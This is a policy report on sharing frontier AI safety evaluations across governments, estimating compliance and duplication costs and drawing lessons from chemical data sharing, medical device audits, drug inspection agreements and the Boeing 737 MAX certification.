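Six governments signed the declaration, including those of Canada and France. So did Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia, along with four civil society groups. The Canadian government's list of signatories does not include the United States, China, Britain, Google, Meta or xAI. It also omits Japan, which Global News named as an endorser. The declaration remains open to new signatures.

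Canada and France are the only members of the Network on the list. The declaration recognises that the Network can help make results comparable, but most Network members have not signed up to the format or the repository. The absence of Britain and the United States matters most, because their institutes do much of the testing before release. OpenAI and Anthropic could partly fill the gap by publishing their own results in the new format.

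The declaration isn't binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. He may be too pessimistic about test methods, since the institutes have cooperated on those for two years without a treaty, and a common format is little burden for an honest participant. His objection is stronger for publication, because a company with an embarrassing result has a good reason to delay publishing it and nobody can penalise the company for the delay.

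### Formal standards and their pace

A more durable common test could come from formal standards bodies, mainly ISO and IEC internationally and CEN and CENELEC in Europe. Their national members send experts to negotiate a draft, then comment and vote on it. Companies and auditors in many countries can then work from one fixed text. In the EU, a standard can also have legal weight, because the AI Act presumes that a company following an official European standard meets the requirements that the standard covers. For the most capable models, the Code of Practice serves as a substitute until such a standard exists.

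*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardised evaluations would make it cheaper for companies to operate across borders, even if the tests were mandatory in some countries and voluntary in others. That is plausible if the standard is still useful when it appears.

An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. If a committee had started work on the Cybench puzzles in mid-2025, when the better of the two models in the Network's exercise solved about a tenth of them, it would finish in mid-2028. But by December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had completed AISI's hardest simulated attack on a company. A test that every new model passes can't show which models are more dangerous, and replacing it might take a committee another three years.

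NIST's "Zero Draft" project is meant to speed up the process by preparing an early text for standards bodies to work from. This should shorten the first stage, although the members still have to negotiate and vote. Standards bodies could also avoid part of the problem by leaving the test questions out of the formal standard, so that the institutes could replace them whenever they became too easy for new models. The standard could still cover the rules for counting several attempts, the settings that a tester must report and the format of a log, all of which change much more slowly than the models do.

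## What does repeated oversight cost, and how much could be saved?

Nobody appears to have measured what several national regimes together cost one frontier developer. Each published estimate covers a single law, and most concern either a draft that never took effect or companies that only use AI. The most detailed estimate for tests and documents under one law is roughly €1 million per model, a small fraction of what such a model costs to build. Sharing that work between authorities would save a developer some money, but avoiding a delayed release could be worth more.

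A developer spends money on running tests, writing documents, and employing people to deal with authorities. It also loses time waiting to release a model and takes on security risk by letting more outsiders examine it. Governments pay for their own testers and regulators.

### Running the tests

Computing time is the easiest of these costs to look up and probably one of the smallest. *EarlyEval* (2026), which proposes a cheaper way to test agents, takes its figures from a public leaderboard of what recent models cost to run on software tasks. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, costs several hundred dollars. A longer test, SWE-bench Multimodal, cost more than $1,000 for two of three frontier models and more than $2,200 for the most expensive.

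*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the average price of running SWE-bench Verified had stayed roughly constant, but that some models cost thousands of dollars to test. It also mentions a $5,000 test of how GPT-4 handles long texts. Such sums are a serious problem for a university group that wants to compare dozens of models, but matter much less to a government or a frontier developer. If four authorities each ran a $2,200 test ten times, they would spend $88,000 in total, and sharing one set of results would save $66,000.

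Staff cost more than running the tests. One estimate discussed below uses a salary of €424,906 a year, taken from an Anthropic job advertisement, for a specialist who attacks models to find their weaknesses. A month of that person's time costs about €35,000, enough to run the $2,200 test more than a dozen times.

### Tests and documents for one law

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) has the most detailed cost figures for developers of large models. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, published it as European negotiators approached their final talks on the AI Act. The analysis estimates the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's proposed duties for these models, which The Future Society considered the most demanding text under discussion. Negotiators eventually adopted a different text.

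Its researchers interviewed experts at AI companies and testing organisations, and looked at compliance costs for cars, medical devices and machinery. They assumed that each model would need five extra full-time staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months, and that it would fail its first outside evaluation and need another. The table gives their results in thousands of euros. The totals and the internal figure for GPT-4 follow from these assumptions.

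| Cost per model (€ thousand) | 10^24 operations | GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | 363 | 508 | 644 |
| Outside evaluations | 101 | 161 | 410 |
| Documents and quality management | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Total | 824 | 1,029 | 1,414 |
| Share of investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society put the investment in GPT-4 at €457 million, including the chips and a year of staff pay. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* uses an Epoch AI estimate of $41 million for the training run alone. The same compliance work comes to between 2% and 3% of that figure. A developer could afford either percentage, but an advocate can make the burden look about ten times larger or smaller by choosing which investment figure to use.

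The estimate is weakest on the price of outside evaluations, because it assumes a mature market with routine procedures. In May 2026 the technology trade association NetChoice told Illinois legislators that frontier audits had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods (*Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315*, 2026). NetChoice was trying to defeat the bill, but if it is even partly right, early audits will cost more than The Future Society expected. Illinois requires these audits every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

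Some published percentages are much higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), which argues for automating compliance, cites a 2021 estimate that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. ACT (2025), a trade association, uses the figure 17.22% to argue that American state laws could hurt small businesses. The estimate predates the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Applying it to The Future Society's investment figure for GPT-4 would give a compliance cost of about €79 million, more than 75 times The Future Society's own estimate. A report with a fixed cost takes up a smaller share of a larger budget, so a percentage that holds for a small project may not apply to a large one.

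### What governments have estimated

Official cost estimates cover high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, rather than frontier models. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, as The Future Society summarises it, put technical documentation for a high-risk system at €20,000–30,000 and a quality management system at about €330,000. In 2024 Germany's statistical office estimated that compliance for a high-risk system would cost about $600,000 to set up and another $100,000 a year, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The Code of Practice for frontier models gives no cost estimate and says only that dealing with systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

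The closest American figure comes from a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. It would have required companies to report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and on very large computing clusters, and to answer the department's questions within 30 days. The department estimated that this would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds (Federal Register, 2024). It was estimating the burden of its own proposal and gave no breakdown of the hours.

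*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) divides the 5,000 hours among 15 companies to get 333 hours each, the lowest figure consistent with the official estimate. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each, or about $100,000 a year at $100.61 an hour, the rate California's economists used for lawyers in a study of privacy rules.

Three industry groups objected that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart quotes an executive who expected a single company to spend between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. At the lawyers' rate, that would pay for more hours than the department expected from all companies combined. But the executive's company helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so she had no particular knowledge of frontier developers' costs.

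Readers have good reason to distrust both sides' numbers. Rinehart, who wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a 2018 review in which federal auditors examined 200 official paperwork estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. He instead asked three chatbots, whose first-year estimates for the Commerce rule ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Those are guesses and add no evidence about real companies.

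### Staff who deal with authorities

Some of the work comes before a company files anything, because it must first decide whether a law applies to its model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists some difficulties in counting training compute, such as whether to include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and whether to count repeated work twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. Two states with the same threshold of 10^26 operations could resolve these questions differently, so one might cover a model that the other doesn't.

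Regulators may then want to audit the count. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would burden companies and divert scarce government staff without making anyone safer, though they don't estimate what the problem costs. They would rather apply the rules to companies that spend above a certain amount on AI research or computing. But a common definition of training compute would remove much of the problem, and governments could agree on one without sharing any tests.

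### Delay and security

No published figure seems to separate the cost of waiting for regulators from the cost of other release delays, but a rough calculation shows why companies care about it. A developer at California's $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day on average. If a delay cost it a tenth of that each day, because most customers kept using the older model, ten days would cost about $1.4 million. That is about as much as The Future Society's total estimate for a 10^26 model, and a larger company would lose more.

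The length of the wait depends less on the number of authorities than on whether they work at the same time. Four authorities that each need ten days would take 40 days one after another, but ten in parallel. Accepting one another's results would also cut the wait to ten days. Parallel testing lets each authority keep its own test, but the developer must support four teams at once. A joint body could lengthen the wait if it had to settle disagreements before answering.

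Security risk is harder to estimate in money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines a proper audit as one based on deep, secure access to unpublished company information. Such access might reveal unfixed weaknesses in safeguards, or how a company protects its model weights. In 2024, the Commerce Department called the information it wanted extremely sensitive and asked the public how to collect and store it.

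If each authority with access has an independent 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one is 1% with one authority and about 3.9% with four. A shared office reduces the number of places that hold the secrets, but its own collection is more attractive to thieves. If it forwards everything to the four authorities, it instead adds a fifth place that could leak.

### What governments pay

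Duplicate oversight also takes up government staff time. California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reported that the state's justice department expected SB 53 to cost it about $2 million a year, mainly for eight posts. The estimate seems to reflect an earlier version of the bill, since it includes reviewing incident reports that the final law sends to the Office of Emergency Services. The analysis doesn't estimate what developers would spend.

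Levi and colleagues explain that Illinois's emergency management agency may charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, with each paying a share. If the agency also spent $2 million a year and five companies qualified, each would owe $400,000, four times the $100,000 of lawyers' time in the example above.

Building tests takes longer than running them. AISI spent five months preparing Zero Energy, for example, and another institute that wanted its own equivalent would presumably need about as long.

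### How much sharing could save

A formula shows when sharing is worthwhile. Let n be the number of authorities, and c the cost of one package of tests and documents that would satisfy all of them. Let k be the cost of coordination, which includes negotiating the common package, running any joint office and answering questions that only one authority wants answered.

Without sharing, a developer that starts afresh for each authority causes a total cost of nc. With sharing, the total is c + k. The saving is the difference:

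(n − 1)c − k

If four authorities accept one shared package instead of each requiring its own, they avoid three duplicates at 1 unit each. Subtracting a coordination cost, k, of 0.8 units leaves a saving of 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 units. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has published a measurement of k.

Developers don't start afresh each time, however. If they already reuse a fraction u of the package, the first one costs c and each later one costs only (1 − u)c. The saving becomes:

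(n − 1)(1 − u)c − k

If u is 0.8, the three later packages cost only 0.6 units in total, so spending 0.8 units on coordination to avoid them loses 0.2 units. With these inputs, sharing results in a net loss once developers reuse more than about 73% of their work.

Reuse of documents is probably high among the American states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how amendments brought New York's law closer to California's. According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois's law generally follows both and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the same as New York's. (CSIS, writing before the governor signed the Illinois law, gave the deadline as 15 days.) CSIS also cites Oxford researchers who compared companies' published safety frameworks with the EU Code and found a great deal of alignment. If software could produce compliance documents automatically, as *Computational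 Compliance for AI Regulation* proposes, u would rise further.

AISI can't reuse a CAISI test unless it is willing to rely on the result, so u for government tests may be close to zero. The formula therefore favours sharing government tests over sharing documents, although governments will probably find it easier to agree on documents.

The net saving also depends on whether coordination costs rise as more authorities join. Suppose the coordination cost, k, is 0.2 units per authority, which gives the same 0.8 for four. With ten authorities and 80% reuse, avoiding nine repeat packages saves 1.8 units but coordination costs 2, so the loss is still 0.2. Adding authorities helps only if including each new one costs less than the repeat package it avoids.

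A joint office could save more if it handled many models. An office that costs $2 million a year would add $2 million to the cost of a release if it handled only one that year, but $200,000 to each if it handled ten. Savings may be smaller in later years, because much of the compliance work happens at the start. California's privacy study put annual costs in later years at 15–30% of those in the first, and the German estimate has a similar ratio. Frontier developers' costs probably fall less over time, since each new model needs new tests.

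If four authorities each demanded the €1.4 million package that The Future Society estimated for a 10^26 model, and the developer reused no work between them, sharing could save at most €4.2 million before coordination costs. That is about 0.2% of the €2 billion that The Future Society thought such a model would require. If the developer could already reuse 80% of the work, sharing could save at most about €850,000.

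### Could one European package serve everyone?

Joel Christoph argues in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026) that documents prepared for EU regulators could become the worldwide default without other countries adopting European law. A company must already prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. If the report contains a standard summary of each evaluation, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read it and decide whether the evidence meets its own requirements. Once one such report costs less than a separate one for each country, companies have a financial reason to use it everywhere.

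He doesn't think this will happen by itself. The AI Office would have to require a common structure, including the model version and the testers' access, methods and statistical tests. If it accepts free-form reports, other countries will design their own templates, and a company may end up preparing five packages. Martino Lena's complaint that the Code leaves companies to decide what is relevant suggests this is a real danger. Christoph also notes that qualified evaluators are scarce and that testing methods are developing faster than the standards needed to compare results.

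His most important caveat is that the argument will probably work best in countries that import AI. A country that wants to build its own industry may prefer a domestic system, even at a higher cost, because it wants to train its own evaluators.

Christoph is probably right that companies will reuse European material, since they have good reason to describe a test only once. It's less clear that other authorities will accept it. California still requires its own documents, even if a company would find it cheaper to reuse the European ones. Countries such as Japan and Australia have few binding filings for a European package to replace, so for now companies would save little there. The argument is strongest for an importing country that is about to write its first rules and can adopt the European format instead of inventing its own.

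A company may also have reasons to keep separate packages. The European report covers a wider range of risks, so sending it everywhere would disclose more than some authorities require. A lawyer worried about later claims might consider the extra drafting worth the cost.

CSIS doubts that European influence explains why frontier laws already resemble one another, and points instead to the same companies, researchers and campaigners taking part in several processes at once. This doesn't refute Christoph, who writes about companies' documents rather than how laws spread. But it means that reuse can increase without anyone treating Europe as the model, and the more it increases, the less a formal sharing arrangement would save.

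### Who would gain

The largest developers would probably save the most money, because they release many models and answer to the most authorities, but they also need the savings least. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage judged even the most intensive requirements in that draft mostly feasible for big companies. Large companies don't always oppose costly rules. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a fierce technology lobby against the Illinois bill requiring audits, but apparently excludes Anthropic and OpenAI from that lobby. The two companies may have thought audits were valuable for safety, or that they could afford them more easily than their rivals could.

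The Future Society's table suggests that smaller developers bear a proportionally heavier burden, at 1.34% of investment for a 10^24 model against 0.07% for a 10^26 model. But the laws now exempt most of them from the heaviest duties. A company that trains its first model just above 10^25 operations may face only the European regime (n = 1), in which case a sharing arrangement saves nothing because there is no second package to avoid. The newcomers with the most to gain are those that have just crossed 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, because they face several authorities but have little existing paperwork to reuse.

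Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a finding that 65% of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. That may be a reason to simplify those laws, but a contact office for frontier developers would not help businesses that only use AI, such as a shop that screens job applicants with it.

Developers could gain from an arrangement that loses money overall. In the example with 80% reuse, they save 0.6 units, but coordination costs 0.8. If taxpayers cover that cost, developers will still want the arrangement. Fees like those in Illinois would give developers a reason to ask whether the arrangement is worth its cost.

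Most of what testing institutes could save is staff time. If four institutes each spent five months building their own cyber test, they would use 20 months of team time. Building one test together could save up to 15 of those months, minus the time needed to agree on the design and secure each copy. An institute with few specialists would benefit most, since it might otherwise have no such test.

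## How much have other industries saved by sharing tests and inspections?

Chemical companies and their regulators save about €309 million a year by sharing safety data, according to the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs the scheme. There is less evidence of savings in other industries. Five regulators let one audit of a medical device maker serve them all, but their report on the pilot gave no figure for money saved. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but did not do so for human medicines across the whole EU until 2019. In all three schemes, governments share evidence but still make their own decisions.

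### Chemicals: shared data, separate decisions

Suppose a German company wants to sell a new pesticide in Germany, Japan and Canada. All three regulators will ask whether it irritates skin, causes cancer or kills fish. Under Mutual Acceptance of Data, which the OECD's Council made binding on members in 1981, Japan and Canada must accept the German test results if the laboratory followed OECD Test Guidelines and the principles of good laboratory practice.

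A test guideline describes a procedure, including which animals or cells to use, at what doses and for how long. Good laboratory practice governs how the laboratory runs a study. The laboratory must write a plan beforehand, put one person in charge, and keep records that would let an inspector reconstruct what happened.

German officials, not the Japanese regulator, inspect the German laboratory, and inspectors from other countries evaluate each national monitoring programme on site every ten years, as OECD's *International Regulatory Co‑operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety* explains. A government with good reason can ask for information about a particular laboratory, and companies can tell the OECD when a country rejects a study. The monitoring officials also train together on an OECD course, now in its 17th round, according to *Gute Laborpraxis als internationaler Standard*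 from Germany's risk assessment institute (BfR). All 38 OECD members take part, along with Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

**How the OECD calculated the saving.** The €309 million comes from the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019). The OECD was estimating the savings from its own programme, and it relied largely on surveys of governments and the industries that benefit. It assumed that companies would sell each new product in three or more regions. It then estimated how much of the test data a second region would refuse without a common system, forcing companies to repeat the tests. The table shows the main inputs, from the OECD's chapter on its method.

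| Product | New products a year | Cost of testing each | Regions | Data refused without the system | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | 11 | €21.5 million | 3.5 | 35% | €206.9 million |
| Biocides, such as disinfectants | 14 | €5 million | 3.5 | 35% | €61.3 million |
| Industrial chemicals | 332 | €0.17 million | 3 | 30% | €44.7 million, partly from computer predictions that replace tests |

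For pesticides, one round of tests costs 11 × €21.5 million, or €236.5 million. Companies avoid repeating 35% of it in each of 2.5 further regions, which saves €206.9 million. This calculation uses the savings formula from the previous section, with 65% reuse. After adding some smaller items and subtracting €8.4 million for meetings, travel and OECD staff, the OECD estimated net savings of €309 million.

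The estimated saving depends heavily on the refusal rate, which nobody can observe because the common system has existed since 1981. If regions would refuse only 10% of pesticide data, the saving on pesticides would fall to €59 million. The OECD considers its rates conservative, since it doubts that countries would accept two-thirds of results obtained by methods other than their own. That argument is reasonable, but the rates are still estimates from a survey.

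Some of the growth in the estimate comes from wider coverage rather than better cooperation. An earlier OECD report put net savings at about €177 million a year, and roughly €61 million of the increase since then comes from counting biocides for the first time. A more recent OECD page, *Chemical safety and biosafety*, puts the system's savings at around €410 million a year.

Common formats for company files and government reviews account for just over 1% of the gross savings, and nearly all the rest comes from not repeating tests. A pesticide company spends €236,500 on the file it submits to its first regulator. A file for a second regulator costs 60% as much without the OECD's format and 30% as much with it, which saves the industry about €2 million a year. Governments save another €2.2 million by starting from each other's written reviews. A full review takes 1.95 person-years, and using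 a foreign review in the common format saves about half of that.

The OECD did not count the cost of delay. Industry sources told the OECD that avoiding delays might be worth about as much as avoiding repeated tests, since a pesticide that misses its registration date can miss a whole growing season. This supports the suspicion that time matters at least as much as paperwork to AI developers too, although the companies had an interest in giving a high estimate.

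The US Environmental Protection Agency says that under the system, countries accept foreign data "for assessment". The agency still decides whether Americans may use a chemical, and it may ban one that Germany allows based on the same study.

Some governments go further and share an interpretation of the data. OECD (2012) describes the Parallel Process, in which a company asks several governments to cooperate on a new chemical and the participants accept a hazard assessment (a judgement of what harm the substance can do). The OECD presented this as a first step towards governments accepting each other's notifications of new chemicals.

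Countries found it too difficult to accept each other's decisions on chemicals. Doa and Schweer, writing for the Environmental Defense Fund in August 2026, say an OECD task force considered whether approval in one country could count automatically in others. The countries gave up the idea because their laws differed and because a chemical's risk depends on who comes into contact with it and how. Confidential business information also limited what they could share. Doa and Schweer were campaigning against a proposal in Congress to make more use of foreign approvals, so they had a reason to stress the failure, but their account fits how the system works.

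The point about exposure applies less strongly to AI. A solvent may be dangerous in a country where workers handle it without gloves and fairly safe elsewhere, whereas a model that can break into a common operating system threatens every country where that system is used. Countries still differ in their laws and in how much risk their governments will tolerate.

AI lacks the stable products and settled tests that help countries share chemical test results. A pesticide's active ingredient is the same molecule in Tokyo as in Berlin, and it will be the same in ten years. A developer can freeze a model's weights, but may change the safeguards and tools around them at any time. Chemical tests do change. The OECD published around 45 new test guidelines and updated or corrected 51 in the decade to 2019, but most were presumably for hazards that toxicologists had known about for years. AI institutes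 have to replace tests because models have become too capable for the old ones to measure.

Monitoring is the missing element that governments could most easily supply. Nobody appears to inspect AI evaluators the way national programmes inspect chemical laboratories, so a regulator that receives a test score from a foreign institute has to trust the institute or repeat the test.

Even if AI regulators copied the chemical system exactly, it would save less money in AI. Testing a pesticide costs about 15 times the €1.4 million that The Future Society estimates for testing and documenting a very large model. If developers released 15 such models a year and the OECD's assumptions for pesticides held, the gross saving would be about €18 million. If every region would otherwise refuse all foreign results, the gross saving would be about €53 million. Running a programme as large as the OECD's would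 cost €8 million, which would reduce either saving.

### Medical devices: one audit for five regulators

Inspectors from several countries may visit a company that makes heart monitors to check how it handles design changes, suppliers and complaints. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a private auditing firm makes one visit for all the participating regulators. It checks the company against ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management at device makers, and the national requirements that apply.

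The members of the Medical Device Single Audit Program are the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, a US Food and Drug Administration page updated in December 2025, also lists affiliates in Argentina, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan. The EU, Britain, Singapore and a World Health Organization programme are only observers, so a company that sells in Europe still needs to satisfy European rules separately.

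The regulators give up little authority. The FDA "may" accept an audit report in place of a routine inspection, but it still inspects companies for compliance with its rules on radiation-emitting products. RAPS's *MDSAP to Continue Past Pilot Phase in 2016* reports that the FDA also preferred to keep the programme out of American law because other countries were involved. That makes the arrangement easier to adjust but gives companies no legal right to rely on it.

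Before recognising a firm, the regulators review its application, assess its head office and watch it conduct audits. They originally planned to watch one audit per firm but later raised that to three. The 13 firms eligible for the pilot, which ran from 2014 to 2016, already audited device makers for Canada. All 13 passed the first two stages during the pilot, but only three completed the whole process.

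The most informative evidence is in FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Final Pilot Report* (2017), in which the regulators evaluated their own scheme. They took a random sample of 61 audit reports that covered all five countries' requirements. Four regulators judged whether each report could support their decisions, while Canada took no part because it relies on certificates instead of reports. Only 36 of the reports (59%) were usable by all four regulators, against a target of more than 80%.

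Three of the four regulators were individually satisfied with the reports, so the joint result understates how useful the reports were to most of them. Many of the deficient reports also became usable once the auditors supplied more information. But a shared report has to satisfy every regulator. If four regulators each accept 90% of reports, and their objections are unrelated, only about 66% of reports will satisfy all four.

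The regulators had also hoped to reach the same conclusions about the same reports at least 80% of the time. They dropped that target before the pilot ended because their different legal criteria made consistency impossible. AI authorities that commissioned a joint audit would probably disagree for the same reason. The AI Office could find that a report said too little about threats to fundamental rights, while Illinois found it sufficient.

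The pilot produced no evidence that companies spent less time on audits. Regulators watched 16 audits and found that none overran the time allowed, though one manufacturer stopped its audit early. This shows that the auditors kept to the programme's schedule, but not how long separate audits would have taken.

Companies were slow to join. RAPS reported that only 45 manufacturing sites had asked to take part by July 2015. By the end of 2016 there were 161, about half the target of 330. Canada had meanwhile announced that it would replace its own audit scheme with the single audit. *MDSAP's Final Pilot Report* (Ramaley, 2017) gives February 2019 as the date from which device makers would need the single audit to sell there. Later growth is therefore weak evidence that companies find the audit cheaper, because those selling in Canada had no alternative.

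Ramaley, who worked for a device maker, thought the programme cost too much. A reader of his article at a 25-person company wrote that an auditor had quoted double the price of an ordinary ISO 13485 audit, with seven days for the first visit and five and a half for each follow-up. These audits would replace American and Australian inspections that came only every three or four years. The company decided to leave the Canadian market. Another reader, at a 45-person company, reported a quote of $36,000 and seemed content. Both comments are unverified, and two are too few to represent the industry. Another critic in Quality Digest argued that avoiding the programme was probably cheaper except for a large maker of high-risk devices that sells in Brazil.

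The small company's complaint makes sense, because a combined audit has to cover every participating country's requirements, and replacing occasional visits with an annual one can easily add work. A frontier developer with customers in many countries is more like the large device maker. A newcomer regulated by only one authority should be free to stay out of a joint AI audit.

This scheme is a closer match for AI than chemical testing is, because it examines how a company works and so depends less on a stable product. An auditor's finding about how a developer decides on safeguards could remain useful across several models. The American and European requirements also share a common core.

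AI has no equivalent of ISO 13485 that every authority accepts, and no group of experienced auditors. The firms authorised to audit in the pilot already certified about 95% of the roughly 3,300 manufacturers with Canadian licences. Frontier AI had no certified auditors, as NetChoice complained. Governments could train and observe AI auditors as the device regulators did, but three recognitions in three years is a discouraging pace.

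### Medicine factories: an agreement that waited two decades

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 covering six sectors, including medicines. Each side would accept the other's inspections of drug factories for good manufacturing practice, the rules on matters such as hygiene, equipment and quality control. An Italian factory exporting to America would then no longer need routine visits from both Italian and American inspectors.

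The agreement gave the two sides three years to establish that their inspectorates were equivalent, but that period ended in 2001 without the necessary findings. The main difficulty was that the EU had common rules but national inspectorates, so the FDA had to assess 15 countries at first, 25 after the EU's enlargement in 2004 and 28 by 2013. In Germany, the states carry out the inspections, which complicated the work further.

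A change in American law and a better method of assessment eventually led to progress. In 2012 Congress explicitly authorised the FDA to recognise inspections by foreign governments that the agency found capable of meeting American requirements. From 2014, FDA staff observed the EU's existing audit programme, in which inspectors from some member states check another state's inspectorate. The FDA could then supplement these audits with its own review of each country's procedures and inspection reports. European officials also assessed the FDA and confirmed in 2017 that its inspections were equivalent to theirs.

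The two sides also needed to trust each other with trade secrets. An inspection report may describe how a company makes its product, and blacking out those parts can make the report useless to another inspector. In August 2017 the two sides signed a commitment that let the FDA give European regulators full reports, including trade secrets.

On 1 November 2017 the FDA began to rely on factory inspections by eight EU countries: Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It added the other EU members in stages, ending with Slovakia on 11 July 2019. Once Slovakia was added, EU importers also no longer had to repeat quality tests on each batch of American medicine if the manufacturer had already done them in the United States. The arrangement initially excluded vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma. Each side can still inspect a factory in the other's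 territory when it sees a need.

Counting the reports exchanged between the EU and the US is not enough to tell how many inspections their agreement has prevented. The FDA chooses which factories to inspect partly by risk, so a European report saves an American inspection only if the FDA would otherwise have made one. If the FDA received reports on 100 factories but would have inspected 40 of them, the agreement prevented 40 inspections. Comparing inspections before and after the agreement is also difficult, because the FDA postponed most foreign inspections in March 2020, eight months after the last EU country joined.

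Officials on both sides wanted to send inspectors to riskier factories elsewhere, particularly in countries whose inspectorates they trusted less, rather than reduce the total number of inspections. Similarly, if AISI could rely on an American biology test, its own biologists could work on a model that nobody had tested.

Inspectors would be easier to assess in frontier AI than in medicine, because a handful of institutes do most of the government testing, far fewer than the 28 assessed for medicine. The British and American institutes have tested models side by side, but those exercises compared results without examining whether each institute was competent, independent and able to keep secrets. The FDA and the Europeans spent years checking this. Medicine inspectors also had detailed written rules to apply, and factories usually change slowly enough that a report stays useful long after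 the visit.

An AI agreement would probably take less time than the two-decade gap suggests, because little happened in much of that period. The decisive work took about five years, from 2014 to 2019. That is still a long time for AI, given that OpenAI hadn't yet released ChatGPT five years before December 2026.

### Effects on trade

Economists have tested whether mutual recognition increases trade, usually by comparing countries that have an agreement with similar countries that don't. Chen and Mattoo (2008), in *Regionalism in Standards*, found that agreements on standards increased trade between the participants but not necessarily with other countries, and that countries that harmonised their standards sometimes imported less from outsiders. Mutual recognition promoted trade more evenly, unless an agreement covered only goods that originated in the member countries, in which case trade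 between members grew at outsiders' expense. The OECD cites its own preliminary research, which also links recognition and harmonisation to more trade in chemicals. These studies can't fully separate cause from effect, because governments may sign agreements with countries they already expect to trade with more. They also concern goods that foreign rules might otherwise keep out, whereas developers already sell most frontier models across borders over the internet. An AI agreement would therefore probably increase trade less, but if it recognised only tests of models built in the member countries, it could disadvantage developers elsewhere, such as in Korea or the Gulf, however safe their models were.

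## What has gone wrong when regulators relied on one another?

European and Canadian regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 without fully understanding a piece of software that contributed to two crashes and 346 deaths. They had relied on the American regulator, which had relied on Boeing. A shared procedure sends most large European data protection cases to Ireland, and one case took more than four years. In 2014, governments that recognise each other's security certificates reduced the range of certificates they had to accept, because the more elaborate evaluations were hard to compare.

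### The Boeing 737 MAX: who checked what

The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft certifies it, and other countries then "validate" that certificate to avoid repeating all the work. Certifying the Airbus A220 from scratch took about 160,000 hours, or about 100 years of work for one person, according to *A Study of Aircraft Certification in Canada in Light of Two Incidents* (2021), by the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities.

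The *Technical Implementation Procedures* agreed between the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out three ways for one authority to handle the other's approvals. Under acceptance, one authority treats the other's approval as valid without issuing its own. Under streamlined validation, it issues its own approval without a technical review. Under technical validation, its experts examine selected parts of the design. A large new airliner goes through technical validation, so the experts' choice of parts matters a great deal.

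For the MAX, EASA concentrated on the novelties that the FAA and Boeing had pointed out, and on differences between European and American rules. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) lists the new engines, electronically controlled spoilers, cockpit displays, cybersecurity and wiring among these subjects. It does not list MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. Nobody had adequately described MCAS to EASA as new or critical. In both crashes, a wrong reading from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

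Canada's regulator, Transport Canada, came closer. It asked about MCAS in 2016, and its pilots flew the aircraft that November. They doubted that the method the FAA and Boeing used to test stalls met American rules. In another test, with the autopilot on, the aircraft unexpectedly climbed away from the altitude they had selected. Transport Canada sent the FAA a "concern paper" on each problem. It approved the aircraft in June 2017 although the FAA had answered neither paper, noting that Boeing had deliveries to make.

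Canadian officials told the inquiry that such papers are common and that these two were mainly about the FAA's methods. But the stall question was a good one, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) later raised much the same doubt. Written by experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, it could not rule out that MCAS and related functions amounted to a stall protection system, which would have needed closer scrutiny. If Transport Canada had insisted on an answer before approving the MAX, it might have learned how MCAS worked.

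### Two different faults

The FAA had delegated a large share of the approvals on the MAX to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to this in principle, since most aviation authorities delegate some work and can do so safely with adequate supervision. But the FAA office that supervised Boeing was probably short of specialists, and there were reports of undue pressure on the Boeing employees. Boeing also made MCAS much more aggressive during development without updating all the safety documents. The FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other, so it could not judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate.

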